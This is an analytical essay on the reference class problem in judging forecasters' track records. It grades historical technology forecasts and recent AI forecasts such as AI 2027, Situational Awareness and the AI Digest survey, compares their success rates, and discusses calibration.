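Philosophers long treated this as a problem for frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects rival theories as well. Subjectivists, for example, hold that probabilities are degrees of belief, but they still have to choose a class if they require beliefs to follow the evidence about frequencies. They can avoid that choice by permitting any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek argues that their theory then gives no guidance about what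 to believe.

Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that John Smith benefits given that he is English and the chance given that he has tuberculosis are then different quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. Hájek concedes that the practical problem remains, because the doctor still has to choose which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real difficulty is deciding what evidence should constrain our beliefs, whichever theory of probability we accept.

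### Choosing the people and choosing the predictions

Anyone who uses a community's record has to choose two reference classes, one for the forecaster and one for the forecast, because each belongs to many groups. If a computer scientist who was once an Extropian makes a forecast about AI, a reader could consult the record of the Extropians, of computer scientists or of that one person.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give an example of choosing the wrong group of people. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, which had few Black members but many Black attendants. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, so she relied on a statistic about race when she could see much better evidence. Readers make a similar mistake,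 with lower stakes, when they judge a forecaster by the community's record without checking whether the forecaster has one of their own.

The choice of predictions can matter just as much. Suppose a group made 40 predictions whose deadlines have all passed. It got 10 of 12 right on computing, but only 3 of 28 on medicine, energy and transport. One of its members now predicts that by 2035 AI will have designed half of the new drugs that doctors prescribe.

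| Reference class | Right | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
| Everything else | 3 of 28 | 11% | 4–27% |
| All predictions | 13 of 40 | 33% | 20–48% |

A reader who thinks of AI as software will give the forecast an 83% chance. Another may think the hard part is getting drugs through clinical trials, and so treat it as a medical forecast with an 11% chance. A third may find both arguments plausible and use the overall rate of 33%. All three have counted correctly, and more data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve which row to use.

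The member's own record may not help much either. If they made four of the 40 predictions and got one right, their success rate is 25%, but the confidence interval runs from about 5% to 70%.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Real records also vary by subject. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

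In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the list on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 5 ("What?") meant a baffling prediction. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would average 2.125 and fail.

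Hines, the futurist who had defended Kurzweil's grades, was surprised by the low result and went through the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. He had already read the panel's results, and Albright was a former client and colleague, so his count isn't fully independent. But his total and the panel's differ by only about four percentage points, whereas Kurzweil's and Luu's grades for Kurzweil's predictions differed by 79.

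The differences between subjects were much larger. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, such as health, materials, defense and aerospace. About 80% of the computer and communication forecasts were correct, while no other field exceeded 50%. The forecasts the panel rated best included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Those it rated worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

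The economist John Kay had noticed the same pattern a few years earlier in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He credits the Hudson Institute with foreseeing electronic banking, fax machines and pocket phones, although it expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer instead of owning computers. Outside electronics he found very few successes. The predicted personal flying platforms, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities had not appeared. Kay picked examples and didn't count, so his article is weaker evidence than the panel's grades, but he wrote it before Albright's study was published and can't have been influenced by it.

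One of Kay's misses was "relatively effective appetite and weight control". Highly effective weight-loss drugs came into wide use about two decades after the deadline.

### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations, some responsible person thought success by 2000 very likely, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives two readings of this. They may have expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, or they may have thought that 90–95% of them each had a high chance of happening, perhaps 65–90%.

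Muehlhauser favors the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than all of these, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the 100 more than an 83% chance. They were right 45% of the time, whereas in studies of confidence, untrained people who say they are 90% sure about general knowledge questions tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

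Kahn and Wiener's calibration, like their hit rate, depends on the subject. Of their 100 innovations, 45 happened. If they gave each a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45. If they gave each a 75% chance, it was 0.34, still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They were overconfident across the full list in either case. On computers and communication alone, though, someone who was 90% confident and right 80% of the time was only slightly overconfident.

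They wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applied to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book, not to the list of innovations, which they called probable.

The lack of a baseline, which Muehlhauser also points out, makes the 80% hard to apply to new forecasts. Many companies already had computers in 1967, so predicting that business use would become pervasive took much less foresight than predicting human hibernation. If the computing forecasts succeeded because they were easier, the 80% rate applies only to equally easy computing forecasts. Kahn and Wiener listed "true" artificial intelligence among the less likely possibilities, and it didn't arrive by 2000.

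### How far ahead the forecast looks

Another way to divide a record is by time horizon, the number of years between a forecast and the predicted event. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the horizon and the forecasting method had statistically significant effects. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

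A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late, and a 20-year forecast up to six. The longer forecasts did worse even though they had more leeway.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but couldn't explain why from their data.

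New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a project for the US Defense Department in which a team checked 310 forecasts and later extended the set to 1,055. Even with the larger set, the team couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. A reference class based on such attributes may therefore have a reliable average and still be little help in judging any single forecast in it.

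Muehlhauser later commissioned the same team to do a follow-up, the Bryce study of 17 documents. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he reports that its results were difficult to learn from, partly because the team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1975 forecast that deep-space communication stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. The description was accurate, but the team marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

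Open Philanthropy's forecasts don't show the decline in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a review of staff predictions about the foundation's grants, reports that "Longer time horizons don't hurt accuracy". The staff wrote their own questions, so they may have chosen easier ones when looking further ahead. A success rate for long-range technology forecasts may also not apply to forecasts about what a grant will achieve.

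### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists who led the US Army Research Laboratory, found a far higher success rate for long-range forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in or around 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

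The grading is probably the main reason this is so much higher than 14%. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically advanced country. It didn't matter how early the technology had arrived or how few armies used it. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a prediction made in 1996 for 2020 would have failed if the technology had arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti defend their rule by arguing that adoption depends on wars and budgets, which a technology forecaster shouldn't have to predict.

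Kott and Perconti made choices that could have raised or lowered the result. They left out predictions that were too vague, and rewrote statements that something was possible under certain conditions as unconditional predictions that it would exist. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing view but gave extra weight to the graders who knew the field best. All the graders worked for the Army, which has an interest in long-range forecasts being useful. The study also didn't measure how many important technologies the forecasters had failed to predict.

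Once again, the forecasts about information did best.

| Category | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons used beyond the line of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons used within the line of sight | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti combined the top three categories into an "informational" group, with an average grade of 0.87, and the other four into a "physical" group, with an average of 0.65. If a grade of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

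The division between the two groups is not always clear. The weapons used beyond the line of sight include swarms of armed drones, munitions that find tanks by themselves and missiles guided by drones. These depend on sensors and computers at least as much as on explosives, so a scorer could reasonably put many of them in the informational group. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that some forecasts didn't fit neatly into any category.

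### Medicine in 2008

The evidence about medicine includes forecasts by people whose interests were close to the Extropians'. In early 1988 the magazine *Cryonics* published "The Future of Medicine", in which Mike Darwin and Steve Harris tried to describe medicine 20 years later. Darwin had worked in clinical medicine for most of a decade, and both wanted to be realistic. They reprinted some of Kahn and Wiener's predictions for readers to laugh at, although these came from the list of less likely possibilities and had 12 years left to come true.

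Darwin and Harris expected that by the late 1990s emergency rooms would be reviving people 30 to 60 minutes after their hearts stopped, and that there would be effective treatments for most autoimmune diseases and a vaccine against the bacteria that cause tooth decay. They also predicted many powerful new antibiotics and, by the late 1980s, appetite suppressants effective enough to treat severe obesity. A blogger who reviewed the article in 2012 thought they had been right about the rising cost of health care, partly right about diagnosis and mostly wrong about everything else. The review gave no count, so it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with Albright's.

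Darwin agreed that the record was bad, and thought he might have done worst in his own specialty, reviving the brain after the heart stops. In 1999 he and his colleagues announced that they could restore dogs to health after 16 minutes without a heartbeat, but 13 years later no drug based on such work was available for people. He said many of the article's other predictions had worked to some degree in laboratories, and blamed regulation and lawsuits for keeping them from patients. If he is right, the important division may be between technologies that companies can sell as soon as they work and those that need years of approval, regardless of field.

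In 1981 Darwin also foresaw some of the cryonics organization Alcor's later financial trouble. Together with his forecast of medical costs, this makes his record look good on money and bad on treatments. But he admitted that while writing the article he kept telling himself that almost none of it would happen within 20 years, and that he felt obliged to come up with something. Asking what he privately expects is therefore a better way to decide how far to trust his judgment than looking up his published success rate.

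### Three ways to choose a class

Reichenbach's rule is to choose the narrowest class that has enough cases, but both "narrow" and "enough" are matters of judgment. Roth and Tolbert give the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year. A class of people identical to Alice in every way would be empty, so the insurer has to ignore some differences, and the death rate it finds depends on which ones it ignores.

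In the earlier example, computing looks like the narrowest class with a useful number of cases. But suppose that of the 12 computing predictions, the ten about hardware were right and the two about AI were wrong. Narrowing the class from computing to AI then lowers the rate from 83% to 0%, although two cases are too few to show much. Gordon Bell, who led research at the computer maker Digital Equipment, had a similarly divided record. In 1975 he forecast that a million-dollar computer would sell for $8,000 by 1997, which proved about right, but his forecasts of software milestones such as speech recognition were too optimistic.

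A rival rule is to choose past cases that share a causal mechanism with the new one. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to a sustained trend. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and lower costs let more people experiment with them, which led to further improvements. On his account, a forecast about another technology belongs with the old computing forecasts if a similar trend is driving that technology, while a forecast about AI doesn't belong with them if AI progress depends mostly on something else.

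The mechanism can also show how to combine classes. The prediction about AI-designed drugs needs both the software and the medicine to succeed. If the two are independent and the old rates apply, its chance of coming true is 0.83 × 0.11, or about 9%. Averaging the two rates would give 47%. But people can invent a plausible mechanism for almost anything, and Roth and Tolbert point out that a mechanistic theory still needs testing against data. Fye and colleagues saw the same advantage for computing that Albright did, but found nothing in their data to explain it.

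The remaining approach is to use several classes and give each some weight. A common method starts from the rate in a wide class and adjusts it toward the rate in a narrow one as the narrow class grows:

estimate = (hits in narrow class + m × rate in wide class) / (cases in narrow class + m)

The wide class counts as m cases of evidence. With m = 10, the computing record of ten out of 12 and the overall rate of 32.5% give an estimate of 13.25 / 22, or 60%, so the scorer doesn't have to choose between 83% and 33%. Statisticians can estimate m from how much success rates differ across many classes, but a single community seldom has enough predictions for this. Somebody then has to pick m, and the estimate is 76% with m = 2 but 42% with m = 50.

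### Choosing the class first

The main objection to all three rules is that people can use any of them to get the answer they want. An admirer can stop narrowing the class when the rate is high, describe the mechanism so that it covers the successes, or choose a small m. A critic can do the reverse. For an AI forecast due in 20 years, either could cite a published study in support.

| Reference class | Graded by | Success rate |
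|---|---|---|
| Military information technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | Kott and Perconti | 87% |
| Computers and communication, 33 years ahead | Albright | about 80% |
| All technology, 33 years ahead | Albright | about 45% |
| All technology, more than ten years ahead | Fye and colleagues | 14% |

Even if a record has no pattern, people can often find a topic that makes the group look good or bad. Suppose a group's 40 predictions each had a 50% chance of coming true, and a scorer divides them into eight topics of five. The chance that at least four of the five come true in a given topic is 19%, so the chance of finding at least one such topic is 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%. An admirer can then say that the group is right at least 80% of the time on that topic, and a critic is just as likely to find a topic on which it was wrong that often.

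The best defense, as with a baseline, is to choose the class before looking at the results. Before grading the record, the scorer writes down which features of the new forecast matter, how many past cases a class needs and how to weight the classes. Scorers who have already seen the grades can ask someone who hasn't to make these choices. In Bryce's follow-up study, for example, the team published its plan in advance. It later had to drop one planned source document and add others to reach its target, but readers could see exactly what had changed.

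This defense is weaker for famous records, because anyone who has read about Kahn and Wiener already knows that choosing "computing" produces a high rate. Choosing a class in advance also doesn't make it relevant.

A scorer can partly test whether a division is useful. In the example of 40 predictions, using each field's success rate as the probability for its predictions gives a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for using the overall rate. This comparison is too favorable to the narrower classes because the rates are scored on the same predictions they came from. A fairer test would calculate the rates from the 20 earliest predictions and score them on the other 20. If dividing by field still helps, the scorer has good reason to keep the fields separate, although the test can't show whether AI-designed drugs belong under computing or medicine.

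Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier when people make many predictions. Suppose one scorer gives every forecast about AI in medicine an 83% chance and another gives each of them 11%. The forecasts they disagree about form their own reference class, which both scorers can check. If 20 out of 50 such forecasts come true, the rate is 40% and both scorers need to change their method. This can work for recurring questions, such as how AI models will score on next year's tests. A single forecast of something unprecedented, such as an AI catastrophe, has no such set of cases, so the scorers may never find out whose class was better.

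## Scoring present-day AI forecasters

AI forecasts from the past few years are easier to score than the Extropians' predictions. Many include dates and numbers, the forecasters can still explain what they meant, and some grade themselves in public. But scoring methods range from following a single imagined future to asking rival groups the same questions, and a forecaster can score well under one method and poorly under another.

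### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass people during 2027. It follows an invented company called OpenBrain and gives figures for its revenue, computing power and test scores. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

A scenario is only one of many possible futures, so a grader has to work out how likely its authors thought it was. The *AI 2027* team later added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a team member, suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean the team expected events to move more slowly than in the story.

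In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated how fast each quantity in its AI 2027 scenario had moved along the predicted path, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half speed. Overall, progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
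| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

A pace of 65% is close to what Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, expected. His median for the takeoff was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. In the scenario, a superhuman AI programmer arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. A year's delay would make it 35 months, which is a pace of 66%. Eli Lifland's median for the same milestone was 2030, which implies a pace of only 34 to 40%. This calculation assumes a constant speed, but it suggests that AI progressed in 2025 about as fast as Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected.

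The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. Grouping gave the authors a lower grade, but it is fairer because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and such closely linked predictions shouldn't count as seven separate successes.

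An error in a graph in the original publication makes another grade ambiguous. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the longest programming task, in human working time, that a model can complete with at least 80% success. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Armstrong's rule requires graders to go by what readers saw at the time, which would make 0.66 the right figure.

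### How a revised estimate changed the grade

The scenario's worst forecast was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and after publishing the scenario, its forecasters decided they had overestimated it for early 2025. By the end of the year, their estimate had risen only to about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

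Suppose forecasters estimated at publication that AI was speeding up research by 10%, and their scenario predicted 30% by the end of the year. They later revise these figures to 3% at publication and 10% at the end of the year. AI's contribution has more than tripled but has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the pace is zero. If they measure from the revised start instead, AI has gained 7 of the expected 20 percentage points, a pace of 35%.

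The authors accept that the revision puts reality behind schedule, but admit that it makes "pace" a less natural measure. One critic found the overall grade of 65% misleading because it mostly reflected things like test scores and data center construction, while uplift, by the authors' own estimate, had reached only 17% of what they had predicted.

### Fifty-three predictions on a tracker

The creator of an independent tracker, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, split the scenario into 53 predictions and gave each a status. AI agents collect the evidence and draft the updates, and he approves every change.

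| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% if the nine predictions that aren't yet testable are left out, and to 87% if the 13 "emerging" ones are left out as well.

Neither the 51% nor the 87% is comparable with the authors' 65%, because the tracker counts predictions while the authors measured speed. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of its predicted pace, every dated prediction would come true, but late. The tracker also includes many statements without numbers. Some of these were easy to get right, and the authors say that one passage, on how companies train their models, was already true when they published it.

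In the tracker, most predictions about what AI could do were running late, while several about security came true early, a difference that an overall percentage hides. For example, AI in the scenario becomes very good at finding unknown software flaws in early 2027, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them about a year earlier.

### A new grade and new dates

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and put the pace at 70 to 90%. Part of the improvement came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a track record has to include them.

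They also reported their failures. Their largest numerical error was on a survey measure of how prominent AI is in the public's mind, which had hardly changed. AI seemed more prominent to them, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. AI may be more prominent, but changing the measure now would be definitional drift. They also admitted that China's government had probably not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as it does in the story.

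The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A scorer therefore has to specify which month's forecast they are grading.

The largest change came on November 10, 2026, in AI's effect on research, which had been the scenario's weakest point in February. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

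In the update, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

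The same evidence counts against their more recent 2026 model. In August, their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. If METR's estimate is right, the squared error on that forecast is at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Quoting only this result, or only the five-month lead that supports the 2025 scenario, would be cherry-picking. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

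Other commentators disagreed about what the evidence meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many forecasters were correcting "their failure to update previously", because what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own work should have persuaded them months earlier.

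Naam (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the scenario with new data on the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figures were 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google.

The two grades for this scenario, five months ahead and more than 100 times too optimistic, appeared within two weeks of each other but concern different companies and different quantities. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its public report, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete. For now, a scorer can only report both grades with their dates. Either could look wrong by the end of 2027, the deadline for the scenario's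 main claims.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he posted online in 2021. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things it drew on. In the post announcing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo explained that he had meant the earlier scenario to continue all the way to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He made that choice before knowing any outcomes, so it wasn't cherry-picking. But it left the record without any 2021 predictions from him about the arrival of AGI, which is the subject people now most want his opinion on.

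In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario claim by claim and found that its technical forecasts had held up, but most of its political and cultural ones had not. Kokotajlo correctly described text predictors becoming chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. His estimate of the computing used in the largest training run of 2024 was also close. But he wrongly expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, such as one run by a Christian coalition. He has since said of the propaganda forecast, "I think I basically missed this."

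Kokotajlo was therefore right about the technology of 2026 and mostly wrong about the society around it. Kahn and Wiener's record was similarly uneven, with their computing forecasts much more accurate than those in any other field. Nardo lists five successes and four failures, but these are examples, not a full count, so they don't imply a 56% hit rate.

Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, where the technology is roughly on track but the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo also thinks *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 post, even though a team spent months on it and its main events were only about two years away. The 2021 post described one version of each year, while *AI 2027* comes with wide date ranges and alternative outcomes. This is more honest about uncertainty but leaves a grader fewer clear statements to check.

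*AI 2027* is also a fairer test than the 2021 post because Kokotajlo was already well known when he published it, so readers would have graded it however it turned out. Many people had noticed him because the 2021 post looked accurate, so its success partly explains why anyone is scoring him.

### Scorecards for an essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes its forecasts within a 165-page argument, so anyone scoring it must first decide which sentences are predictions. In March 2026, one reader had Claude choose the essay's main claims and check them against current evidence, and had a rival model, Gemini, criticize the results in two rounds. The reader supplied the instructions and the presentation. Another reader soon complained that the scorecard neglected the arms race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay, and the scorecard's creator added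 a section on it. Using an AI model can save a grader time, but the model can leave out a central claim.

A second scorecard reduces the essay to six claims. It rates three as on track: growth in AI's abilities, growth in computing and the level of investment. Two remain open, including AGI by 2027. It counts the sixth, that openly available models would fade, as wrong because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders. The only claim with a final verdict was therefore wrong, so summarizing the results as "three on track, one wrong" would misleadingly suggest a 75% success rate.

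Some readers disputed even that miss, arguing that Chinese companies had kept up by training their models on the outputs of American ones. The scorecard's creator then wondered whether Aschenbrenner's prediction was a case of "right mechanism, wrong conclusion". Under Luu's rules, a forecaster gets credit for a correct prediction even when the reasoning is bad. If graders also forgive a wrong prediction when the reasoning is good, almost nothing will count as a miss.

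The first scorecard listed revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. It gave his forecast as $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 and compared this with a best figure of $60 billion. But it was still March, before the deadline, and a reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad. The scorecard's creator agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and softened the wording.

With later figures, the grade depends on whose revenue counts. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. In September, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion. The forecast came true almost exactly on time if it was for the leading AI developers combined. But the comparison with a "best" figure implies that it was for a single company, in which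 case Anthropic's revenue was still more than a third below the forecast two months after the deadline. In contrast, the industry was on course to invest more than Aschenbrenner projected.

*AI 2027* looks too cautious on the same figures. Its leading company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was ahead of that by about 70%. A scorer who checked only revenue would conclude that Aschenbrenner was too bullish and *AI 2027* was not bullish enough, though both expected very rapid progress.

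### Who answered the AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids the problem of extracting predictions because its organizers wrote the questions. They recruited most of the 421 respondents through posts on X and a monthly newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Epoch AI describes the respondents' outlook as fairly common in the AI safety community.

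| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
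| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The near-perfect median on FrontierMath, the survey's best result, is partly luck. The median was about 30% too low among people who responded before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% too high among those who responded afterwards. These errors nearly canceled out in the combined figure.

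The worst result was on revenue, where the median forecast was little more than half the actual figure. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion.

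Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions, 77% of these ranges did, which suggests good calibration. But all the respondents forecast the same seven outcomes, so this is seven tests of the group, not hundreds. Only about 35 to 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may refer to the earlier figure.

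The survey is a good record of its respondents' forecasts but not of the AI safety community's. Respondents were readers of one newsletter who chose to take part, and people who expect AI to matter a great deal probably had more reason to do so. Three-quarters of respondents answered the revenue question. The organizers also chose topics that matter most to people who expect AI to automate its own development, and about half the survey concerned tests related to such automation. Epoch AI wrote the analysis of the survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the graders weren't outsiders.

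### Eight years of annual predictions

The State of AI Report also chooses its own questions and grades the answers, but it follows strict rules. It words each prediction so that readers can check it within about a year, never edits the wording after publication, and gives a reason for every verdict. According to the report, the "partial" grade covers predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved.

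Partial hits matter more than they used to. They made up only eight of the first 59 predictions, but five of the ten for 2025. The other five were two full hits and three misses, so the score for that year is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit. Across all 69 predictions, the two scores differ by only nine points.

The State of AI Report is stricter about dates than Kurzweil was. Its 2018 edition predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 edition marked this as a miss, and the score did not change even after chips became the center of American export controls in 2022. A forecaster using Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category could have argued for credit.

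They say they predict technology companies better than they predict dealmakers and governments. With half credit for partial hits, their industry predictions scored 75%, compared with 38% for both investment and geopolitics. But their six policy predictions scored 67%, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. They also made only four predictions each on investment and geopolitics, so turning one miss into a hit in either category would have raised its score from 38% to 63%.

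The record also lacks a baseline. The paper is right that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular deal collapsing. But it gives no probabilities, and no other forecaster answered the same questions. A hit rate of 48% is excellent if a well-informed outsider would have given these events a 20% chance on average, but ordinary if the outsider would have said 50%.

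### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

Unlike the other designs, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had rival groups give probabilities for the same events. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

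| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved. If they effectively count as one result, the experts' advantage is closer to three to one.

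Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The experts' advantage on AI was partly offset by climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. The actual cost was $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI because they understood it, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own technology and high expectations turned out to be right for AI.

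Individual participants in both groups couldn't beat the simple rules "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. They were far better than educated members of the public, however. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts helped a lot, and the median may have slightly outperformed "nothing changes", but it didn't outperform "the trend continues".

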